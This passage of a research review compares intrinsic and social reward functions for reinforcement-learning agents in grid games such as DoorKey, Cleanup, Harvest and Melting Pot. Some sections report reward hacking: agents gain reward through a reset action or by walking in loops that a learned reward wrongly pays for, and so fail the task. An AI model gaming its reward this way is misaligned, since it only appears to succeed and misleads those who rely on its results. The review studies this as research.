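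All four weights of the CMA-ES drive are positive, so $V$ is never below zero, and an agent can earn at most the starting drive, $V(h_0) = 0.6396$. Normally it earns this gradually, by looking around, picking up the key, opening the door and so on. With the reset, it earns the full amount with one press on the first step. Picking up the key then brings no intrinsic reward, since that need is already zero.

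Before running the test, Metoyer used the sign of this starting payoff to decide what to predict. If it had been negative, pressing at the start would have cost the agent reward. It was positive, so he predicted that learning would collapse, and it did:

| Measure | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean area | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Agents that solved DoorKey | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Mean intrinsic reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
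| Share of steps spent on "done", last tenth of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |

The agents with the reset collected nearly all the intrinsic reward available and mostly failed the task. They did worse than agents with no intrinsic reward, whose mean area was 0.286, but that comparison used different seeds and Metoyer had not planned a significance test for it. The random-search drive's starting payoff is also positive, at about 0.175, so by the same rule it should cause problems too, but Metoyer tested only the CMA-ES drive.

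A positive starting payoff gives an agent a reason to press, but not to give up the task, because an agent that presses once and then walks to the goal gets the payoff and nearly all of the task reward. For the satiation reward, Metoyer checked 200 layouts each of DoorKey and an easier KeyCorridor task. In every layout, some route that solved the task earned more than any behavior that didn't. Yet only 2 of 80 agents with the reset solved DoorKey, compared with 71 of 80 without it. On KeyCorridor, none of the 20 agents with the reset succeeded, while all 20 without it did.

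The agents were not pressing "done" compulsively either. An agent acting at random would press it on one step in seven, or 14.3%, and by the end the agents with the CMA-ES drive pressed it about half as often. Their other choices stayed close to random. A random agent soon presses "done" by accident, which wipes out the rewards that would have led it to the key and the door.

That still doesn't explain why they did worse than agents that were never rewarded for pressing. Metoyer suggests that PPO itself may contribute, though this is also untested. PPO rescales its estimates of how good each action was within every batch of experience, so frequent rewards for pressing can make the rare reward for reaching the goal count for less. A small change in the world made the satiation reward useful again. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 agents with that reward solved DoorKey, and with a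 penalty of 0.1, all 20 did.

In Random ABC, the reward still worked when new agents were given four diagonal moves. Those moves only added ways to reach the same objects, whereas the reset changes the needs that this drive takes as input. A test with new actions should therefore include some that directly affect the reward's inputs. Since no training world had a reset, Metoyer recommends adding any shortcuts that designers can foresee to the training worlds.

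All of these results come from PPO with almost the same settings. Metoyer did not vary how strongly PPO encourages random actions, which could matter a great deal for agents that stay nearly random. The worlds also contain no other agents, and none of the four needs involves one. A second agent in the room would affect this drive by changing the learner's view or by opening a door, in which case the learner would collect the toggle reward for a door it had not touched.

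## Evolved social rewards in the Cleanup and Harvest games

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, evolved a reward for agents in multiplayer games. The reward depends only on how well each player is doing. They ran the search in Cleanup and Harvest, which need different kinds of cooperation, and found different reward weights for each. No published study seems to have tried either reward in the other game, but the weights and some related experiments give an idea of what might happen.

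### A river to clean and apples to spare

Both games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly. Five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps, and each sees only the 15 × 15 squares around it. An agent gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple. Agents can also fire a beam at each other, which reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

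In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while waste builds up in a river some distance away. The apples grow more slowly as waste accumulates, and they stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Every episode starts just beyond that point, so the agents have no apples to eat until one of them cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river leaves the apples to the others.

In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), the first paper to use both games, gives the regrowth rates. An empty spot with at least three apples within two squares has a 0.05 chance of growing a new one at each step, so regrowth takes 20 steps on average. With one apple nearby, the chance is 0.005, or 200 steps on average, and with none it is zero. An agent that takes the last apple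 in a patch gets a reward of 1 and stops the patch from regrowing for the rest of the episode.

Hughes and colleagues also found that both games meet their definition of a dilemma. Let $R_c(\ell)$ and $R_d(\ell)$ be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when $\ell$ of the $N$ players cooperate. The definition requires that players earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$, and more than cooperators whom defectors exploit. Defectors must also earn more than cooperators when few players cooperate, when many do, or both. To measure the payoffs, they trained agents in altered versions of the games, where some agents could not clean in Cleanup or could not pick apples in sparse areas in Harvest.

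### A reward with fourteen numbers

The reward function of Wang and colleagues is a very small neural network with two hidden units. At each step, agent $i$ receives its task reward plus

$$u_i = v_1\max(0,\; w_1\cdot f_i + b_1) + v_2\max(0,\; w_2\cdot f_i + b_2)$$

Here $f_i$ is a list of five numbers, one per player, with the agent's own always first. Each of the two units has five input weights $w$, a bias $b$ and an output weight $v$, so fourteen numbers define the reward.

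In the version that worked best, the input for player $j$ is a running total of its task reward $r_j$ that fades with time:

$$e_j^t = 0.975\,e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

An apple counts for half as much after about 27 steps. If a player eats one apple every ten steps, their total settles around 0.1/(1 − 0.975) = 4. The total reflects how much the player has eaten recently, and the smoothing matters because two players rarely eat at the same moment.

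Wang and colleagues also tried a forward-looking version, whose inputs were the players' own estimates of their future task reward. It generally did worse and was less stable, probably because the inputs are of little use until the players learn to estimate well.

Each agent also observed its last intrinsic reward when choosing its next action. The network therefore gave the agent both a motive and some information, as the novelty bonus did for the foraging agents. Here the information was about how the other players were doing.

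### Three ways to select a reward

Wang and colleagues trained a population of 50 agents in 500 games at once, with five players drawn for each game. As the agents learned, weaker ones periodically copied the trained policy and settings of fitter ones, and the program made small random changes to the copied settings. Each change to a reward weight added or subtracted 0.1. Fitness was a moving average of task reward per episode, minus fines.

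They compared three schemes:

- **Individual networks, random matching.** Each agent had its own reward network, which evolved according to that agent's own return. The program drew the players for each game at random.
- **Individual networks, assortative matching.** The program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and put agents of similar rank together. In Cleanup it counted the steps they had spent cleaning. In Harvest it compared their return with the group's average and treated a lower return as more cooperative.
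- **A shared network, random matching.** Reward networks formed a separate population. In each game all five players had the same reward network but different policies. The policies competed on their own returns, while the reward networks competed on the total return of the group.

Evolutionary theory predicts that random matching with selection on individual success will not produce altruism, and the results roughly agreed. Groups without a reward network earned about 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, which is what they get by picking apples as fast as they can. Individual reward networks under random matching did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest.

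Assortative matching with individual reward networks led to very high returns in both games. Agents without a reward network did no better under assortative matching than under random matching. The shared network used no signal of who was cooperative, yet it did as well as assortative matching with individual networks and about as well as a reward that Hughes and colleagues had designed by hand.

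However, the shared scheme both gives all five players the same reward and selects that reward for its effect on the group. Wang and colleagues did not report a version in which five players had different networks that were all judged on the group's total, so it isn't clear how much the sharing itself contributed. Because every player in a game had the same reward, the winning one was also never tried among players who lacked it. An agent that had it might clean the river while four selfish players ate.

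### What the weights reward

By the end of the search, one of the two output weights in the shared network for Cleanup was close to zero, while both weights in the Harvest network were large and had opposite signs. The biases showed a similar pattern. The input weights were positive in both games but otherwise arbitrary. Wang and colleagues conclude that Cleanup needed only a simple reward, which an agent receives when others are rewarded. They suggest that Harvest needed a more complex reward to keep the others from taking too many apples.

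In Cleanup, the evolved reward has one working unit and positive input weights, so an increase in anyone's income, including the agent's own, can only raise it. It cannot penalize an agent for being richer or poorer than the rest, because that would require input weights of opposite signs. The search therefore matched the performance of a hand-designed fairness reward with a reward that does not account for fairness.

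Harvest is harder to interpret because two units with opposite signs can do different things. One possibility is that they discourage the whole group from eating too fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every input weight is 1, the output weights are 1 and −2, and the biases are 30 and −30. If $S$ is the sum of the five incomes, the reward is $S + 30$ up to $S = 30$ and $90 - S$ beyond that. If the group eats 0.75 apples per step, or 750 per episode, $S$ settles at 30, where the reward peaks at 60. If it eats three apples per step, $S$ moves toward 120 and the reward toward −30.

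The other possibility is that the evolved reward compares the agent's income with everyone else's. If one unit gives more weight to the agent's own income and the other to everyone else's, the difference between the units depends on who is ahead. The output weights and biases alone are not enough to determine which possibility evolved.

The size of an output weight also means little without the input weights, because for any positive $c$

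$$v\max(0,\; w\cdot f + b) = \frac{v}{c}\max(0,\; c\,w\cdot f + c\,b)$$

An output weight can be ten times larger in one network than in another and have the same effect if the input weights and bias are ten times smaller. The signs of the weights are more informative because this rescaling cannot change them. It would also help to know how much the weights vary when the whole search is repeated in one game. Members of a single population copy each other, so similar weights within one population are weak evidence that the game requires them.

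### The swap that nobody has reported

During the search, Wang and colleagues paired each reward network with many different policies, which they say forced it to generalize across them. They evolved and reported a separate set of networks for each game, although their pseudocode draws each episode's environment from a distribution and so could have mixed Cleanup and Harvest. They did not report testing networks evolved in one game in the other.

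They also did not report freezing a finished reward network and using it to train new agents from scratch in the game where it evolved. The original agents had learned while the reward was still changing, and many had inherited their policies, so this control would have to be run before the swap.

Swapping the networks between the games would be unusually easy. Both networks take the incomes of five players as inputs, and in both games an apple is worth 1 and a fine is worth −50, so the inputs would need no conversion.

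The weights may differ because the search found a separate solution suited to each game. If so, the Cleanup network should leave Harvest groups at around 400 or lower, since it rewards agents whenever anyone eats and could encourage them to strip the patches even faster. The Harvest network should leave Cleanup groups at around 0.

Alternatively, both networks could be versions of one drive, a concern with everyone's recent income, and differ only in their settings. In that case, a network moved to the other game might lose some of its benefit, but adjusting a few parameters should restore it. For example, an experimenter could keep the ten input weights from one game and search again for the two biases and two output weights in the other.

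But success in that test would be hard to credit to evolution. The input weights were arbitrary apart from being positive, so random positive ones might do just as well. In that case, only the decision to compute a reward from the players' incomes would carry over, and Wang and colleagues made that decision themselves when they designed the network. The "one drive" view is much more interesting if a single frozen network helps in both games, or if a frozen rule can determine its own settings from observations, as the mapping from tasks to rewards did for the foraging agents.

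The swap could also work in only one direction. A Cleanup group that earns 275 per episode has an average $S$ of about 11, well below the speed limit in the invented example. Below that limit, the reward is $S + 30$, which for this purpose is the Cleanup reward plus a constant. A Harvest network of that kind could therefore work in Cleanup, because its second unit would never affect the reward there. In that case, the near-zero weight in Cleanup would show only that the second unit was unnecessary there, not that it was harmful. If the Harvest network compares players instead, it would be more likely to fail in Cleanup.

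### Hand-designed rewards in both games

Several researchers have put the same kind of designed reward into both games, which is the nearest available substitute for the swap. Hughes and colleagues used inequity aversion, an idea from behavioral economics. Their agents lose reward when their recent income $e_i$ differs from that of others:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j - e_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i - e_j,\,0)$$

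The $\alpha$ and $\beta$ terms are crude models of envy and guilt, respectively. Hughes and colleagues tried many values and reported their strongest results at $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a single pair for both games.

When guilt and envy were tested separately, guilt worked better in Cleanup and envy in Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents cooperated well, with two of them cleaning regularly. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt, because it produces apples for others to eat. Envy did not help, because fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, while one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable by fining whoever took too much. However, the fines greatly reduced the group's reward. Either term would therefore have lost most or all of its benefit if moved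 alone from the game it suited to the other.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward that doesn't depend on other players' incomes at all. It pays agent $k$ for changing what others do:

$$c_k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\big\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

The first distribution is how likely agent $j$ is to take each action, given what $k$ actually did. The second averages those probabilities over the other actions $k$ could have taken. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. In one Cleanup group, an agent with this reward learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so the others could tell from its movements when there were apples they could not see.

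All three versions of the influence reward raised the group's return in both games. In Cleanup, agents that predicted the others' actions for themselves earned 392, compared with 89 for ordinary agents and 275 for agents with inequity aversion. In Harvest, they earned 588, compared with 485 and 750. But Jaques and colleagues searched for the best settings in each game separately, and the weight on influence was always higher in Harvest, in one version four times as high. Agents still did well when results were averaged over the five best settings for each game, so the exact weight may not matter much. The researchers did not report using one game's settings in the other.

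They also tested a simpler reward, close to what evolved in Cleanup, that gave each agent its own task reward plus $\eta$ times the sum of everyone else's. They searched for $\eta$ between 0 and 2 in each game, and the best value was 0.85 in both. This is the best reason to expect that the evolved Cleanup reward would help in Harvest, and it counts against the idea that Harvest needs something more complex. However, the cooperation was very unequal. In Cleanup, every group that earned more than 20 points left at least one agent with nothing.

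Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used a reward with two settings. The selfishness setting controls how much an agent's own return counts relative to the other player's, and the fairness setting controls how much equality counts. With two players, they chose the same selfishness setting for both games but different fairness settings.

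| Designed reward | Setting | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Envy, guilt | 5, 0.05 | Same pair |
| Jaques and colleagues, influence through actions | Weight on influence | 0.146 | 0.224 |
| Influence through messages | Weight on influence | 2.752 | 4.825 |
| Influence with predicted actions | Weight on influence | 0.620 | 2.521 |
| Sum of others' rewards | Weight on others | 0.85 | 0.85 |
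| Wei and colleagues | Selfishness (1 is fully selfish) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Same reward | Fairness (lower is fairer) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The differences between the fairness settings may not be meaningful, because Wei and colleagues found no significant difference when they varied this setting between 1 and −1 in Harvest with five players. Returns declined late in training at all of these values, so a selfishness of 0.3 was not enough to solve the five-player game. Their comparison of methods in Harvest also used only one random seed.

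Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, recently tested benevolence and inequity aversion side by side. They used five agents in Clean Up and seven in Commons Harvest, which has the same basic rules as Harvest. Their benevolent reward adds the average recent income of the other players, much as the evolved Cleanup reward does. These are the average total returns over eight runs:

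| Added reward | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 211 |
| Benevolence | 1,530 | 657 |
| Inequity aversion | 964 | −1,935 |

Benevolence helped in both games. Inequity aversion helped in one but did serious harm in the other, where agents fired at each other, although its results there varied widely between runs. Mohamed and colleagues tuned the weights for each game, so this is still not a swap of a fixed reward between games. The results do suggest that caring about others' income carries over better between these games than comparing incomes does. Scoring a social reward only by the group's total can hide how little some agents earn. The poorest benevolent agent earned nothing in Clean Up and 0.6 in Commons Harvest.

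### Knowing what others earn

The evolved reward depends on perfect knowledge of every player's task reward at every step, even for players out of sight. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real agents rarely have this information, and suggest replacing it with a noisy or local signal, such as a smile or a frown. This input makes the evolved reward easy to swap between the two games, but could also make it useless where players can't observe each other's task rewards.

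Mohamed and colleagues tried having each agent estimate the others' rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applied that prediction to what it saw happen to others. For example, an agent that has eaten apples can tell that another agent gains something by eating one. During training, the agents still had access to everything the others observed and did, but not to their rewards.

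In Clean Up, benevolent agents with these estimates earned 1,512, about as much as those that knew the true rewards. In Commons Harvest, the same approach averaged −1,604, and results again varied enormously between runs. A setting chosen to favor equality earned 214, about the same as having no social reward. Benevolent agents did better, earning 416, when the estimates directly changed how strongly an agent reinforced its actions instead of being added to its reward. Mohamed and colleagues think Commons Harvest is harder because the penalty of 50 for being hit dominates what the agents learn to predict, and because the part of their network that processes images was not trained to recognize rewards. A social reward that works in both games with perfect information could therefore fail in one of them when agents have to estimate how the others are doing.

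## Social rewards tried in new tasks and with new partners

Agents that cannot observe others' rewards might still acquire a social reward from feedback, much as children learn from praise. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a learner that builds a model of its caregiver's rewards and keeps learning from that model after the caregiver leaves.

### A reward learned from a caregiver

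The learner moves around a 5 × 5 grid with three blocks in it, and each step forward costs it 0.045. When it reaches a green square, the caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 and a new grid appears. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict the caregiver's reward from the learner's situation and action. Once the caregiver leaves, these predictions take the place of the missing rewards:

$$U = R_{\text{task}} + P\,R_{\text{caregiver}} + (1-P)\,R_{\text{internal}}$$

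Here $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after it leaves. Learners without the network soon stopped going to the green square once the caregiver left, because moving now brought only penalties. Learners with the network kept performing as well as those whose caregiver stayed.

Each learner acquires this internal reward within its own lifetime, so it is not an evolved drive. Only the motivation to earn the caregiver's rewards and the ability to model them are built in. But the network gets no new feedback after the caregiver leaves, so researchers can test it in much the same way as an evolved drive.

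Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained learners in grids with one block, then removed the caregiver and moved them to grids with five. Some learners kept their policy unchanged, some learned for another 6,000 episodes from the internal reward, and some learned for another 6,000 from the caregiver's true reward. Over ten runs, learners with the internal reward did significantly better than those with an unchanged policy. The internal-reward learners did not differ significantly from those with the true reward (p = 0.32), though ten runs are too few to show that the two rewards were equally good. The pattern was similar in a few hand-made grids, except one where all the groups already did about as well as possible.

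Rong and Kleiman-Weiner expected this because the network only has to evaluate one step at a time, while a policy has to get a whole sequence of steps right. However, the learners seem to have started with their old policies, so this was not a full transplant. Testing a new learner with a random policy would show whether the internal reward can teach the task from the beginning. It might well, because the network's training data included the caregiver's responses to the learner's early, clumsy behavior.

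The internal reward failed when the network had only a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the learners' internal reward went up while the number of goals they reached went down. Some walked in loops that the network wrongly rewarded. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call this reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It can happen even when the network's average error is small, because learning draws the agent toward whatever the network rewards too highly.

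There was also a two-player version, in which a boulder blocks the other player's path to a goal and the caregiver rewards the learner when that player reaches it. After the caregiver left, learners without the network stopped moving the boulder, while those with the network kept helping in newly generated grids. These grids were of the same kind as before, so the result shows that the helping lasted but doesn't show whether it would carry over to a different task.

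The other player was also a fixed program that walked to the goal if there was a path and otherwise stood still. It could not refuse help, return it or take advantage of it. The learner would presumably behave the same way toward a ball that rolled to the goal once the path was clear, so the experiment cannot show that the reward is about another agent. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner mention a related problem, which is that if the caregiver gave the reward for moving the boulder, the learner would come to value moving boulders and not the other player's success.

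### Trained agents among strangers

Partners that respond to how the learner treats them are a harder test. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer games that tests agents with new partners. The experimenter trains a group of agents, called the focal population, to play a game with each other. The experimenter then freezes their policies and has some of them play the same game with "background" agents they did not train with. The score is the average return of the focal agents alone.

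In the about 85 test scenarios, the focal agents may be the majority, which tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers are present, or a minority that has to fit in with the strangers' habits. Leibo and colleagues trained most background agents with special rewards that produced a particular behavior, and sometimes combined several behaviors with simple rules. In Clean Up, for example, one kind of background agent cleans the river only while others are cleaning.

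They trained focal agents with three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version that learned from the agent's own reward and a prosocial version that learned from the group's average reward. The table gives the average return per focal agent across the three algorithms, calculated from the published scores. Returns in the columns for strangers are also averaged over all of a game's scenarios with background agents.

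| Game | Selfish, own group | Prosocial, own group | Selfish, with strangers | Prosocial, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0.0 | 99.4 | 87.3 | 165.4 |
| Commons Harvest, open field | 16.2 | 60.3 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Commons Harvest, closed rooms | 67.6 | 23.5 | 58.1 | 13.6 |
| Chicken | 14.3 | 23.6 | 27.6 | 14.8 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 9.7 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

In Chicken, two players who both defect get the worst outcome. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players need to make the same choice, but each prefers a different one.

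New agents learned from the same fixed social reward in each game, so the own-group columns show how that reward worked in different environments. It helped in three of these five games, made little difference in Bach or Stravinsky, and did harm in the closed version of Commons Harvest. In that version, the apples grow in rooms that a single player can defend, so a selfish agent already has a reason to let its own apples grow back. Sharing rewards also makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions led to reward, and an agent may do nothing because it gets a share anyway.

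When the prosocial agents met strangers, their advantage shrank in Clean Up, disappeared in the open version of Commons Harvest and reversed in Chicken. In Bach or Stravinsky, they did as well in their own group as selfish agents did, but much worse with strangers. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had only learned to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. The researchers found the same problem in Stag Hunt, where cooperating is risky unless the other player cooperates too.

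Clean Up was the exception, since only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random there. Selfish agents earned nothing among themselves but earned something with strangers, probably because some strangers cleaned the river.

Prosocial agents look better if the score counts the returns of the strangers they play with, called background agents. Background agents generally earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. In Chicken they earned far more, though their returns were slightly more unequal, probably because not all of them could find a prosocial partner.

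### Freezing the reward instead of the policy

Melting Pot freezes the policy during testing, so a prosocial agent cannot learn to deal with defectors who exploit it. Its failure shows that habits learned among cooperators work badly among defectors. The same reward might have produced better habits if the agent had learned among defectors.

In a transplant, an experimenter would freeze the reward and train new learners among the background agents, some with the drive and some with only the task reward.

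Leibo and colleagues did train some agents in nearly this way, but without a social reward. These "exploiters" were new selfish agents, each trained directly in a single test scenario for up to a billion steps. In one Clean Up scenario, the exploiter earned 722.6, almost twice as much as the best agent with a frozen policy. In another, it earned 160.3, while the best prosocial agents earned 250.5 without any chance to learn about their new partners. In a third, the exploiter earned nothing, while the best prosocial agents earned 28.4.

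So a selfish learner can do badly even when it trains with exactly the partners it will meet, and a social drive might help. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters might do better if they shared rewards within their group. Training exploiters this way would be the frozen-reward test for their prosocial reward, but they did not report trying it.

The two tests can easily give different results. In one Melting Pot game, players earn a reward only if they choose the same color, no matter which. An agent whose group settled on red will do badly among strangers who choose blue. But a new learner with the same reward can learn to choose blue, so the reward passes even though the policy fails.

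A drive can also be the cause of the failure, as in a simple social dilemma. Suppose that two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns 0 and the defector earns 5. A learner values its own payoff plus $w$ times the other player's. Against a partner that always defects, the two choices are worth

$$\text{cooperate: } 0 + 5w \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 1 + w$$

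so the learner prefers to cooperate whenever $w$ is above 0.25. With a weight of 0.85, which worked best for Jaques and colleagues in both Cleanup and Harvest, it would cooperate forever and earn nothing. A task-only learner would earn 1 per round. More training would not help, because the learner is already doing what it values most. With a weight of 0.5, it would still cooperate with a defector but would defect against a partner that always cooperates, since 5 is more than 3 + 1.5.

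Whether natural selection would keep such a drive is a separate question, which depends on who meets whom.

### Rewards for predictable behavior

A few researchers have tested other social rewards with new partners. In *ELIGN*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents for behaving in ways that their teammates can predict. They took the idea from animal groups such as swarms, whose members coordinate by anticipating their neighbors' movements. For example, if two agents have to cover different goals and one can predict that its teammate will take the nearer goal, it can head for the remaining one.

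Each agent $i$ learns a model $f_i$ that predicts its next observation from its current one and its action. Its intrinsic reward is

$$r_i = -\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} \big\| o'_{i\cap j} - f_i(o_{i\cap j},\,a_i)\big\|$$

where $N(i)$ contains the agents within its view, including itself, and $o_{i\cap j}$ is the part of its observation that agent $j$ can also see. The reward is highest when the predictions are exactly right. An agent has no access to its teammates' models, so it uses its own as a stand-in. The model also takes the agent's actual action as an input. Strictly speaking, then, the reward is for actions with predictable results, whether or not a teammate could have guessed the action.

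In games with opponents, Ma and colleagues also tried the opposite reward, which encourages agents to be unpredictable to the other team. Someone therefore has to tell each agent who its teammates are, and would have to do so again when transplanting the reward to new partners.

For the partner test, *ELIGN* formed teams from agents that had trained in separate runs and did no further learning. Its supplement reports the average task rewards per episode, where higher is better.

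| Task | Task reward only | Predictable to itself | Predictable to its team | Unpredictable to opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering several goals | 435 | 471 | 512 | – |
| Same, with agents of different sizes and speeds | 561 | 676 | 700 | – |
| Hiding the goal from opponents | 129 | 248 | 190 | 229 |
| Escaping from predators | −32.1 | −16.8 | −19.4 | −31.0 |
| Keeping opponents from a goal | −2.8 | −5.0 | −3.1 | 27.2 |

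In each of the five tasks, at least one version of the reward beat the task-only baseline. Agents trained on the task reward alone scored lower with new teammates than with familiar ones in all five. Agents rewarded for being predictable to their team scored at least as well with new teammates as with familiar ones in four. Many of these changes are small compared with the variation between runs, but the pattern suggests that the reward led separate groups to adopt compatible habits.

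However, the new teammates had learned from the same reward as the agents they joined, so the test changed the teammates' training history but not their drive. It doesn't show how a predictable agent would do among teammates that had never been rewarded for being predictable. Ma and colleagues say they did not study malicious teammates. They also found that performance fell when they added noise to the agents' predictions, so teammates that are hard to predict could make the reward less useful.

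### Rewards for responding to a partner

Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, were concerned that agents trained together come to expect particular behavior from each other and stop paying attention to what their partners actually do. Their reward, transfer empowerment, measures how much one agent could affect another's next action:

$$\mathcal{E}^{k\to j}(s) = \max_{\omega}\; I\big(A^j_{t+1};\,A^k_t \,\big|\, s\big)$$

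$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much agent $k$'s action reveals about agent $j$'s next one. The maximum is over every way $\omega$ that agent $k$ might choose its actions. Suppose a speaker has four signals and a listener moves in a different direction for each. The transfer empowerment is then $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, even if the speaker always sends the same signal. The actual mutual information would be zero in that case, because the signal never varies. If the listener ignores the signals, both measures are zero.

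Transfer empowerment only requires that an agent's partner would respond if the agent acted differently. This is its main difference from the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, which depends on the influence that agents actually have. An agent with that reward may have to keep varying its actions to earn it, even after it has found the best ones.

Van der Heiden and colleagues tested both rewards in three tasks in which a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. In the simple task, the speaker has a signal for each landmark. The two harder tasks have more landmarks than signals, so the speaker does better by giving directions. The hardest also has obstacles, and the listener cannot see the landmarks. The table gives the average distance to the target (lower is better) and the collision rate in the hardest task.

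| Added reward | Simple | Harder | Hardest | Collisions, hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| Actual influence | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |
| Transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |

The same added reward nearly doubled the distance in the simple task, made little difference in the next task and helped in the hardest one, so its benefit depended on whether the task required the listener to respond from moment to moment. The comparison with actual influence is less informative because that method trained agents separately, while the other two trained them with a shared critic.

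No agent in these experiments met a new partner. Van der Heiden and colleagues say they did not focus on good performance with new partners and leave it to future work. Testing this would be particularly interesting because the responsiveness that makes a listener useful to an honest speaker also makes it easy for a dishonest one to mislead.

### A drive to be understood

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, propose that humans have an innate drive to understand others and be understood by them, even when doing so brings no other benefit. They tested several versions of this drive in a very simple world based on an experiment with people.

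Two agents move around a circle, and each receives a signal when it crosses the other agent, a stationary object or the other agent's "shadow", which follows that agent at a fixed distance. The shadow moves exactly as the other agent does, but that agent receives no signal when its shadow is crossed, so it cannot respond. The shadow is therefore a control for whether a drive is about other agents or only about things that move like them.

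Curiosity alone did not make the agents prefer each other. This reward favored events that an agent had confidently failed to predict, and agents could also find such events by playing with the shadow or the stationary object. Three other rewards did lead them to spend more time with each other than with either:

- **Imitation.** The agent earns a reward for copying a pattern of crossings and for producing one that the other then copies.
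- **Influence and impressionability.** The agent earns a reward when its actions increasingly predict what it then observes of the other, and when what it observes increasingly predicts its own later actions.
- **Anticipation.** The reward is the same as for influence and impressionability, but both agents act with a delay of two steps, so they have to anticipate each other to stay coordinated.

One further task shows how such a drive could lead to cooperation. Only one agent knew which half of the circle was the target, and only that agent earned a reward when the other agent was there. Without the social reward, the other agent had no reason to go there and did not cooperate. With it, the informed agent learned to guide its partner to the correct half, because interaction was itself rewarding. Removing the reward for being influenced, while keeping the reward for influencing, made the guidance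 less effective, although the same change had not affected how often the agents met in the original task.

Fernando and colleagues designed these rewards by hand rather than finding them through a search, so the rewards are candidates for an evolved drive. The influence reward has been transplanted in two modest tests, one to agents with delayed actions and one to the task with one informed agent. Both tests used the same circle and a partner with the same kind of drive. No one seems to have tested the reward with unfamiliar partners, with partners that lack the drive, or in a different world.

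The agents in each pair learned policies specific to each other, and Fernando and colleagues do not expect those policies to work with other agents. A Melting Pot test would therefore probably make this drive look useless, even though the same reward might let a new learner coordinate with almost any willing partner. Fernando and colleagues suggest drawing a random pair from a larger group for each episode, then testing the policies with people. Training this way could produce a policy that works with many partners, but the test would still evaluate the policy rather than the drive.

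### Other reasons for doing well with strangers

An agent can do well with unfamiliar partners because of the partners it trained with. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe many ways of playing a game and then write each one as a program. Agents trained with these programs as partners and were tested with other programs that people had specified in advance without a language model. The paper reports each agent's result with its worst partner as well as its average, which matters because a good average can hide complete failure with one partner.

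One of the four games is Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. Agents trained with varied partners scored 31.2 with their worst unfamiliar partner, compared with 11.2 for the best earlier method and 0 for agents trained only with partners from ordinary self-play. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6. In a simpler game, in which two players must meet at the same landmark, training with varied partners and the best earlier method scored almost the same, at 1.41 and 1.40.

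Teiletche and colleagues also varied how many kinds of partner the agents trained with, while keeping the amount of training the same. Overcooked agents that trained with only one or two kinds failed completely with at least one new partner. With three or more, the average result with the worst partner rose to as much as 39.

None of these agents had a social drive. They all learned from the team's score but differed in the partners they trained with. If an experimenter trained agents that had a drive with eight kinds of partner, and task-only agents with just two kinds, the experimenter could mistake an effect of the partners for an effect of the drive.

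An agent may not need to learn from rewards to do well. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which 23 teams' agents faced 51 unseen scenarios. Eight teams beat the best earlier agents, and the successful approaches included hard-coded and rule-based ones. Such a program can have a rule for recognizing a defector and walking away without having anything that corresponds to a drive.

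Memory can have the same effect in a trained agent. The focal agents in Melting Pot have recurrent networks, so they can watch a stranger and then treat it differently, even though their policies are frozen. A drive may have helped produce this ability during training, but so may the task reward or the need to deal with changing partners. Training a second group with the same memory and partners but no drive would show whether the drive contributed.

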